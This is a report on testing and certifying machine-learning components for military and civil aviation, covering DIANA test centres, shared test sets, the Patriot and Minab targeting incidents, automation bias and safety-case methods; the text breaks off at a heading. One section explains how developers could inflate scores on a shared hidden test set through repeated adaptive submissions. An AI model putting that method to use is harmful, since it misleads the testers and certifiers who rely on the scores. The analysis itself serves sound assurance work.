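### NATO's DIANA test centres

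The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) helps companies develop products with both civil and military uses. It has a network of more than 200 test centres in Europe and North America. These are laboratories, testbeds and field sites at existing institutions, which join through their defence ministries (NATO). DIANA selects the companies through competitions, and its 2026 group of 150 is its largest so far (NATO DIANA). In the latest call, each winner gets €100,000 and access to the centres (NATO DIANA). Companies can apply for more money to cover test fees.

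One of the centres is at Politehnica Bucharest, a Romanian university. Its *Test Center* offers a driving simulator based on real data, datasets the university collected itself, and tools for explaining a model's outputs. A developer of a robot vehicle could get useful advice there, but most centres in the network were not set up specifically for learned components.

DIANA also planned to open a Living Lab in Poland on 30 March 2026 and give companies access from the autumn. NATO DIANA (2026) describes it as a middle stage between technical tests at a centre and full field exercises. A company can test its product against sensors that another company has already installed, so the company doesn't control every part of the test.

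The network exists mainly to help young companies improve and sell their products. NATO DIANA's *Test Centres* promises technical feedback and field tests, but it mentions no common scenarios or pass marks. A good result in Bucharest may therefore mean something quite different from one in Poland. There also seems to be no public collection of results that a military certifier could consult.

### Civil aviation

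*Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) presented CDAO's plans for JATIC at an FAA summit, but there seems to be no civil counterpart in which a regulator tests competing learned components on the same hidden data. The FAA and EASA have worked with one company at a time. For example, FAA staff flew in Daedalean's Cessna, which gave the agency and the company early contact but did not show how Daedalean's system compared with others.

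A civil facility could be valuable because images from many airports are expensive to collect. Even if a network works at all 14 of Daedalean's airports, its failure rate at new ones could still be as high as 19%. If five companies each filmed 14 different airports and gave the images to a regulator, each company could train its network on its own images, and the regulator could test it on the 56 airports the other four filmed. A network that works at all 56 probably fails at no more than about 5% of similar airports. The obstacle is that companies would have to give away some of their most valuable data, or at least trust the regulator to keep it from competitors.

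### Whether approvals reuse the results

Shared facilities save the most work when one authority accepts tests that another has already done. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering says in its guidance that sharing and reusing test results among testers and certifiers is necessary for success. Kapusta and colleagues also assume that programmes can fit existing safety and security documents into a new assurance argument instead of repeating the tests.

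The US armed services do not have to accept each other's test results. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) gives the example of a model that the Air Force has certified to predict faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would do their own evaluation and would not have to read the Air Force's. Each service decides for itself which statistical methods to accept, how many samples are enough and which attacks to test against.

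The Navy is partly right to start again. Ship turbines run at different loads and in salt air, so an error rate measured on aircraft engines is a poor guide to the error rate on ship turbines. But if the Air Force has shown that the software computes the network correctly on a particular processor, that evidence still holds on a ship with the same processor. The Navy could accept it and spend the time saved on collecting turbine data. A shared facility would make this easier if it reported error rates separately from evidence that the software runs correctly.

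Courtney, a US Navy officer, proposes a joint board that would require more assessment for riskier systems. After one service certified a maintenance model, the others would have 15 days to review how it fits their own systems. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would still need a full joint assessment. Each model would come with a file on its training data, tests, components and licences. Courtney expects the services to resist, and suggests giving them their authority back if the board misses its own deadlines in the first 18 months. Congress has ordered a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, due by June 2027.

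No public document seems to show an authority approving a learned component because of results from JATIC, VENOM or a DIANA centre. The closest case is the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment. Its trials supported the judgement that the aircraft's testing had been adequate, but they evaluated a whole crewed aircraft.

There also seems to be no public case of two facilities testing the same learned component and reaching the same finding. If both used the same images, agreement would only confirm that the first facility had counted correctly, because a frozen network produces the same output for the same image every time. The second facility would have to collect its own images to learn more about the network.

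### How a shared test set wears out

A shared test set becomes less reliable each time a developer learns something from it. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18,400 independent images to measure one network's error rate to within a percentage point, with 95% confidence. To do the same for 1,000 networks at once, a facility needs

n = ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 53,000

Testing 1,000 times as many networks requires less than three times as many images. The facility could still rank two networks in the wrong order if their true error rates were less than two percentage points apart.

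The calculation works only if developers fix all 1,000 networks before seeing any scores. In an extreme example, half of the 53,000 images contain a drone, and a developer submits 1,000 programs that each guess using a meaningless rule. The facility returns the exact scores, and by luck about half are slightly above 50%. The developer reverses the answers of the other programs, so that all of them score slightly above 50%, and then combines them by majority vote. The combined program will get about 54% of the test images right but only 50% of new images, because it is still guessing. The test result is off by four percentage points, although the formula seemed to limit the error to one.

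Honest developers do a milder version of this whenever they keep the changes that raised their score and drop the ones that lowered it. The facility can limit the damage by telling them less. The table gives the number of images that the same formula requires under different rules, if the developer learns nothing about the test images except the result:

| Rule | Networks the formula must cover | Independent images needed |
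|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 18,400 |
| Up to ten attempts, told only pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 10 | 30,000 |
| Ten attempts, told only pass or fail, continuing after a pass | 1,023 | 53,000 |
| Ten attempts, told the score to the nearest percentage point | About 10<sup>18</sup> | 226,000 |

The second column counts every network the developer might submit, depending on the answers it receives. If each answer is only pass or fail, there is one possible first network, two possible second networks, four possible third networks, and so on, for a total of 1,023 over ten attempts. If testing stops at the first pass, the developer continues only after a failure, so each attempt has one possible network. These are worst cases, and most developers would weaken the test less. Ten attempts answered with scores can still require far more data than 1,000 networks fixed in advance.

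Developers need details to fix faults. A team told only that its detector failed will not know that it mistakes helicopters for drones in fog. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore requires two test sets. Testers share one with developers, who can study their failures on it, but never share the second, which must have no examples in common with the first or with the training data. CDAO advises from experience that teams keep some data in reserve, because a team dividing its data "will almost certainly get it wrong the first time".

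The manual also calls for adding images to the hidden set over time. New images offset some of the wear from repeated use and can cover new conditions, but they make old scores harder to compare. If last year's detector scored 97% and this year's scores 96% on a larger set, the new detector may be worse or the new images may be harder. The facility can check by running last year's detector on the new images, so it needs to keep old versions of the detectors.

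The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which developers used to train the X-62A's first dogfighting agents. If VENOM's agents are trained the same way, the Pentagon's most detailed rules for keeping test data independent don't apply to them.

### Secrecy, ownership and the host

A hidden test set is only as independent as the people who keep it, and their numbers are falling in the United States. The *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) requests $112 million for operational test and evaluation, down from $336 million the year before. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports a watchdog's finding that weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" because of staff cuts. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep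 pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

Outsiders also have less access to test results since the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports in August 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). In those reports, DOT&E had kept the details of the F-35 trials classified but published the number of trials, the simulator's known faults and the main limits on the findings. A facility for learned components could likewise publish its sample sizes, failure counts and rules for repeated attempts while keeping its test images secret.

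Commercial rights can stop a second organisation from testing a model. Courtney notes that the Pentagon often buys AI under ordinary commercial licences, which may restrict a model to one programme or group of users. Older contracts can leave it unclear whether another service may use the model, so lawyers may have to check them one by one. Courtney proposes a standard clause that would let every part of the department use, modify and test a model, but it would apply only to new contracts, and some companies might refuse it. Services also label their data differently, so even when the rights are settled, testers may have to relabel their images before they can run someone else's model on them.

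Shared scenarios carry a risk because every developer will train for them. Suppose the common test for drone detectors contains four types of drone, and three companies train their detectors until each detector misses only 1% of these drones. If an enemy then sends a fifth type that all three detectors miss, an army that bought from three suppliers to be safe has no detector that works against it. Separate tests designed by different people might have prepared at least one company for the fifth type.

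The manual requires the hidden set to include faulty inputs and examples unlike the training data, which should expose some of these shared weaknesses. But it instructs testers to take their scenarios from existing ones, such as those used for defence planning, and allows synthetic images. If the planners did not expect the fifth drone, the hidden set may not contain it either. Testers can reduce this risk by adding recordings from current operations and letting people who had no part in the planning try to defeat the detector.

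## Accidents in service and human supervision

Testers choose the conditions in tests and simulations, but a system in service is exposed to broken equipment, missing messages and other people's mistakes, sometimes all at once. Its operators may also not behave as its designers expected. Operating experience can therefore reveal wrong assumptions that no test was designed to check.

The service record of learned components is still thin. Few of them hold safety-critical roles in civil aviation, where regulators have so far limited them to the lower assurance levels. Armed forces use them more boldly but rarely publish how often they use them or how often they fail, and both numbers are needed to calculate a failure rate. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted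 strike?* (2026). Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can work out whether AI-assisted strikes go wrong more often than others.

The best-documented accidents involve an older system, the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot identified its targets with rules that engineers had programmed, so these were not failures of a learned component. But its crews, like anyone supervising a learned detector, had little time to decide whether to believe the computer when it labelled something as hostile.

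### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

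The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found weaknesses in almost every safeguard:

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them |
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the airmen did not know |
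| Unencrypted identification signal | The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes |
| Information from other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbour |
| Flight routes | Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account |
| The crew's judgement | Training taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |

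The crew's query mostly repeated evidence the computer had already used, because the lack of a reply was one of the features by which it identified hostile missiles. The query was therefore not an independent check on the computer. A view of the wider airspace could have given the crew new information, and the inquiry thought it would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

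Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its path changed. But if the label had been right, waiting could have led to the deaths of the Patriot crew. According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, puts the time at less than ten seconds.

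On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reported. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

US Central Command concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but found that the rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

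### Why the crews' trust was misplaced

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and destroyed at least eight. The panel's full report is classified, but its public summary includes the amount of exposure, which accounts of military accidents often omit. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights among some 60 Patriot units.

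The failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. Hawley reports that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. This is also about one shooting per 20,000 friendly flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft, which puts the rate near one in a million. The rate per engagement is the most relevant to a crew deciding whether to fire, while a pilot would reasonably care about the rate per flight. A developer could truthfully quote the rate per possible observation.

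The mix of friendly and enemy objects explains much of the difference. Suppose the computer recognises every enemy missile and misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000. In a heavy attack with 900 missiles, the 41,000 friendly flights would add about four false alarms, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be false. With only nine missiles, the same four false alarms would make up about 31% of all alarms. Trusting the computer would be sensible in the heavy attack but dangerous with nine missiles, even though its accuracy is the same. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

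Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had revealed the misclassifications before the war. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and crews didn't learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators could make up for the computer's mistakes but never tested whether they could, and the war exposed that assumption.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT.

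A New York Times analysis of satellite images, videos and social media posts establishes part of what happened, as Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues describe in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. It had public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. A precision strike hit the school at about the same time as the base. A verified video shows a Tomahawk missile, which only the United States uses in the war, striking the base.

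US forces also used AI to choose targets in this campaign. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help select weapons. Maven is Palantir's software platform for combining intelligence from many sources. Its use in the campaign does not show that it selected the school or made a mistake.

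The explanations for the strike come from people who spoke anonymously:

- In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that Central Command had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labelled the school as a military target. They described these findings as preliminary and thought new technology was an unlikely cause.
- In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to check old intelligence again, and that officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed their account.
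- In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that a Pentagon investigation had found that both outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed.

These accounts agree about the old data but disagree about the role of AI. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. MyJoyOnline reports that the head of Palantir's British business said it is up to armed forces how they use AI targeting tools.

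According to Barnes and colleagues, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to point out places of interest to intelligence officers but did not create targets directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If a supplier cannot find out whether its model was involved in an accident, it cannot use that accident to improve the model.

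The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but O'Connor reported on 26 November that it had still not released them. An independent investigation reached Central Command in April, and an official told KEYT that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In June, senators tried to block the defence secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In October, Crust News relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

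Old data can cause such a strike without any AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for an arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had checked the site. A learned component could make such errors more common by speeding up targeting, or less common by detecting a sports field in a recent image. The Minab strike does not show which effect is larger, because nobody outside the military knows how many targets Maven helped to review or how many mistakes it prevented.

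### How people supervise automated advice

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. All the students could see instruments that were always correct. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when the instruments contradicted it. They did worse at monitoring than students who had no aid.

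In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI are less likely to make this mistake. In their survey experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, participants could receive a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and change their answer. The researchers also varied how they described the AI system.

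People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to follow it too readily, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also mattered. The pattern with experience suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a trained crew.

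Displays that show a system's current confidence can help professionals use it. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, and the other half also saw a constantly updated estimate of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

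A display that shows a system's confidence is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. Daedalean's landing network, for example, greatly underestimated its errors at unfamiliar runways, so its estimate would have reassured a pilot when the guidance was least accurate.

Making people answerable for their decisions has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to account for how they used the automation, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful in general. In a later experiment, students made fewer errors when researchers held them accountable. Naming a responsible officer, as British military rules require, may therefore be less effective than choosing and training operators who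 check the automation anyway.

Training has to be demanding to make a difference. US Army investigators criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills", and Hawley's team recommended practice in judgement and problem-solving instead. The Army also tried a new command centre designed to give the people deciding whether to fire a better view of the airspace. When it tested these changes with a new software version in 2006, simulated shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to friendly fire were still far too common. The soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the required performance, so the test is weak evidence of how well properly trained crews would have done. An Army evaluation concluded that the existing training standard was inadequate for operating the new version.

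### When a human decision counts as a safeguard

Safety standards relax some requirements when a human supervises the system. Under MIL-STD-882E, the base-defence gun's drone detector needs less analysis if an operator checks independent sources before deciding whether to fire. This is justified only if the operator has enough time to check, has information that could expose a detector error, and does not depend on the same evidence as the detector.

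An operator who sees only the detector's label and the camera image does not meet the last condition. If a helicopter looks like a drone in poor light, both the network and the operator may misread it, just as two networks can fail on the same image. A separate radar track or a flight plan would be much more useful. In the Patriot crew, a person was in charge of the decision but had little time and almost no independent information, so an assessor should not have given that arrangement much credit.

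The same applies in civil aircraft. Daedalean's level C rating for undetected wrong guidance assumed a pilot who could see the runway. In fog, the pilot has no independent view of the runway, so the argument for level C no longer holds, even though the pilot is still flying. The manufacturer could limit the system to clear weather or provide another source of guidance.

An assessor of Minab would need to know how long people spent reviewing targets, but these times are not public. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer than that, because many teams work in parallel and planners prepare many targets before a war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence.

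If CNN's sources are right, people bypassed the warnings at Minab. MIL-STD-882E ranks warnings below design changes and protective devices. The platform could have included a protective device, such as a lock that withholds a target until someone has compared it with a recent image, though this would delay some legitimate strikes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. Palantir has since made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

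### Measuring the supervisor

Engineers can test how well an operator catches errors the same way they test a monitor. Suppose a safety case claims that the gun's operators catch 90% of the detector's wrong labels. By the zero-failure rule, the operators would have to catch 29 wrong labels in a row to support the claim with 95% confidence.

A realistic test is difficult to run. If the detector is wrong once in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 29,000 encounters to see 29 errors. They can insert errors more often, say in one encounter out of ten, and finish after 290. But operators who see a mistake every few minutes will learn to look for them, while a crew on a quiet base may go for months without seeing one. The shorter test will therefore probably overestimate the operators' performance. Testers can reduce this problem by hiding a few artificial errors in ordinary training over a long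 period.

Records from service can supply the rest, if the system logs each recommendation, what the operator could see, how long the decision took and what happened afterwards. If operators accept 99.9% of recommendations, the system may be excellent, or the operators may have stopped checking. To find out, someone has to review a random sample of accepted recommendations and count how many were wrong. Lewis considers such review more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision, because without it an armed force cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

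## Structured arguments that combine the evidence

No single test, proof or trial is enough to approve a learned component. A network that scores well in tests may still run incorrectly on the aircraft's computer, and correct code does not help if the network misses runways. Engineers therefore write a safety case, which explains how the pieces of evidence fit together and why they justify putting the component on an aircraft. The UK's Defence Standard 00-056 already requires military contractors to produce one.

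The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence that a learned aircraft component needs, from the quality of its requirements to tests of the finished software. It does not specify how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality, so a safety case has to establish that for the particular system.

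### A small safety case for the runway finder

Engineers start a safety case with one claim and break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the notation, which has separate boxes for claims, evidence, context, assumptions and the reasons for splitting a claim in a particular way. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

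For the runway finder, the top claim could be that the display is acceptably safe for helping a pilot stay on the centreline. The context limits this claim to daylight approaches to paved runways, in visibility of at least 8 km, by a pilot who can see the runway. Within these limits, undetected wrong guidance is a major failure, with a target of 10<sup>-5</sup> per flight hour.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
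|---|---|---|
| The requirements and the design domain are right | Hazard assessment, reviews by pilots | The description may omit a condition, such as wet runways |
| The data cover the design domain | Counts of images per condition, checks of a sample of labels | Some conditions may have only a few images |
| The network is accurate enough on new runways | Tests at airports absent from training | Success at 14 airports is consistent with failure at 19% of others |
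| The aircraft's computer runs the same network | Comparison of outputs on the same images | Outputs may differ on other images |
| The pilot and the rest of the system can deal with the remaining errors | Monitor tests, simulator trials with pilots | Pilots may trust the display too much |

The top claim depends on all five sub-claims. If engineers are 95% sure of each one, their doubts could add up to 25%, so they may be only 75% sure of the top claim. To be sure of reaching 95% overall, they would need to be 99% sure of each sub-claim. Nobody can put an exact figure on the value of a pilot's review, but the calculation shows that a case can be weak even when all five sub-claims are fairly strong.

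The doubts can also have a common cause. If the design domain omits wet runways, the first three sub-claims will probably be wrong together.

True evidence can also fail to support the claim above it. Suppose the network places the corners correctly in 98% of test images. To get from that result to a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, the engineers need separate evidence for how long errors last, how many produce a believable but wrong display, and how often the pilot would notice.

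### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for building such a case, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template with blanks that engineers fill in for their own system. Patterns save effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

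Engineers begin with scoping, in which they decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet, given what the other parts and the people will do. These requirements do not yet mention machine learning. The pattern assumes that they are correct, so engineers have to justify them in the safety case for the whole system.

In the requirements stage, engineers turn the safety requirements into measurable ones. For a car that must recognise pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away, Hawkins and colleagues suggest locating each person to within 5 pixels and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The network must also perform as required across the expected range of lighting and poses. Experts then review whether a component that met these requirements would keep the system safe. A single accuracy figure can hide the worst errors because it counts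 all errors equally, even though reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30.

The data stage requires data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting kidney failure that was trained on data that were 93.6% from men, although doctors would use it for women too. Engineers write an explanation of any such gap and keep a log of how they collected and altered the data.

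During the learning stage, developers train several models, compare them on internal test data and record why they chose one. A separate team then verifies the chosen model with data that the developers have never seen. This team tries to make the model fail, for example with images that combine low sun, worn markings and a wet surface. It can also prove properties of the model mathematically, but has to justify why those properties matter in practice. A proof of local robustness, for example, provides little evidence of how the model performs in rain.

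In the deployment stage, engineers list their assumptions about the computer, the sensors and the surroundings. They check these assumptions and repeat tests on the real system, and arrange to monitor it for the rest of its life. If something fails at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one, perhaps to collect more data.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system, a wildfire alert system and a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis. Safety requirements for the sepsis tool were hard to define because the condition and its treatment are so uncertain, and clinicians had to work out the requirements with the engineers. Paterson and colleagues list defining precise safety metrics, justifying the data and monitoring systems throughout their life as open problems.

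AMLAS covers only the learned component, so engineers have to combine it with guidance for the whole system. Users of the 2021 version also have to support some important claims themselves, including that the test computer represents the one in service. This matters because one processor instruction changed the outputs of the network in the helicopter weight estimator.

### The Overarching Properties

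AMLAS follows the development of a model step by step. The Overarching Properties instead describe what must be true of a finished product, however its developers made it. They grew out of an FAA workshop in December 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the three properties:

- Intent means that the written description of the product's behaviour correctly and completely captures what the people responsible for it want, including what the safety assessment and the law require.
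- Correctness means that the product matches this description under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The landing-gear horn can fail each of the three properties. If the engineers forget to write down the flaps condition, the horn lacks intent. If the code reads the flap switch backwards, the horn lacks correctness. Leftover code that mutes the horn violates innocuity, because no requirement calls for it and it could silence a real warning.

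A regulator could approve any product that has all three properties, provided that three are enough. Holloway says the approach assumes they are, which nobody has yet demonstrated conclusively. He also expects regulators to keep examining how developers work, since nobody can be certain that a complex product has the properties.

The group that wrote the properties first tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has them. In 2018, European case studies showed deficiencies in that approach, so the group turned to explicit arguments. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) treats the complaint that the properties are too abstract to be practical as a misconception. But a company that uses them has to work out much more for itself than one following DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives at level A, and it has to persuade the regulator that what it has worked out is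 enough.

### Steering to the centreline at level A

General Electric's study for the FAA applies the Overarching Properties to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown. Any future system that lands an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated would include this kind of steering. The researchers had already tried their approach on a level D system, and they assumed level A for this one to make the analysis more demanding.

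Cameras on the nose, left wing and right wing each feed a separate perception unit. In each unit, an input filter monitors for unfamiliar images and controls which images reach the neural network. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and that line. A flight management system compares the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

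The researchers traced how a problem in one network could become a catastrophe:

| Level | Missing guidance | Wrong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The filter rejects an unfamiliar image, so the network gives no output | The network misreads a slightly distorted image |
| Perception units | All three units stop supplying data | The combined data mislead the flight management system |
| Aircraft | The aircraft loses automatic steering | The aircraft steers the wrong way |

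#### How the argument links them

Engineers have to establish intent by showing that the requirements are right and that the training data suit the foreseeable conditions. They also have to establish correctness by showing that the network meets its requirements, both after training and on the aircraft's computer. They use one set of data for development and a logically independent set for the final check.

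Innocuity needs a different approach, because engineers cannot trace the parts of a neural network to requirements. The researchers replace the search for unneeded parts with a search for harmful behaviour. Engineers list every way the component could contribute to an unsafe effect and write a requirement to address each one. The list includes wrong answers, which are normal for a network but can still cause an aircraft to leave the runway.

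Some requirements apply to parts of the aircraft other than the network. A network cannot detect its own errors, so the flight management system must announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row. Engineers can develop and check that rule using conventional methods under the existing standards.

The argument is valid only if the list of failures is complete. The researchers acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for a real-world system and that their own list is not exhaustive. Their example therefore shows the form of an innocuity argument but is not a complete one.

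The rule about disagreement also does not apply when two units agree on a wrong answer, even if the third is right. Ten cycles may also be too long, but the study does not specify how long a cycle lasts. At 60 metres per second, an aircraft covers 60 metres if the ten cycles take one second and 600 metres if they take ten. Announcing the failure does not keep the aircraft on the runway if nobody is on board to respond.

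#### What the images show

The researchers used a public dataset from a flight simulator, with 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images. All show the same runway at Grant County International Airport, from a camera on the right wing. The model's creators had shrunk each image to 8 by 16 brightness values to keep the network simple.

The table gives the mean squared error for three of the five networks the study compares. This measure combines errors in distance and angle, so it is not in metres.

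| Training images | Tested in the afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all conditions clearly helps. The paper uses the network trained this way as its example and presents it as evidence of an ability to generalise across light conditions, though its error at night is still four to six times as large as by day.

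A filter that rejects images unlike the training data would still let night images through, because about a quarter of the training images show night. If all three units use this network, they will all be less accurate at night. The test images cannot show how often the units would then agree on a wrong answer, because none of those images come from the nose or the left wing.

The study's example requirements state that the network must compute the angle but set no limit on the error, so it remains unclear whether the error at night is acceptable. A level A case would need such a limit and evidence that the whole system meets it. When the researchers chose this example from four candidates, they gave no weight to how much verification evidence already existed.

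The study provides a structure that connects a network's mistakes to dangers for the aircraft and shows where safety also depends on other parts of the aircraft. It does not show that a level A network is safe enough, and it is neither FAA policy nor an approval. The study lists several open questions, including how to define an abnormal image, how to measure a network's failure probability and how to test whether data are representative.

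### The Nimrod safety case

A well-structured argument can still be wrong, and the people who write it may not be looking for errors. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

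Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. The safety case had taken almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. According to the report's executive summary, people assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the safety case became a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

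A long safety record is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a fleet of 30 aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, has gone 30 years without a fatal fire. By the zero-failure rule, those 270,000 hours rule out only rates above about one fire in 90,000 hours. At that rate, the fleet would average one fatal fire every ten years and still have a 5% chance of going 30 years without one.

The inquiry proposed shorter "Risk Cases" rather than the abolition of safety cases. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* summarises the proposal, which was that these should be easy to understand, proportionate to the danger and written by the organisation itself. This advice is hard to follow for a learned component, whose safety case may need thousands of test results, data records and design decisions. Engineers can keep the argument short and the records separate, so that a reader can find the weak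 points without reading everything.

### Arguing towards a wanted conclusion

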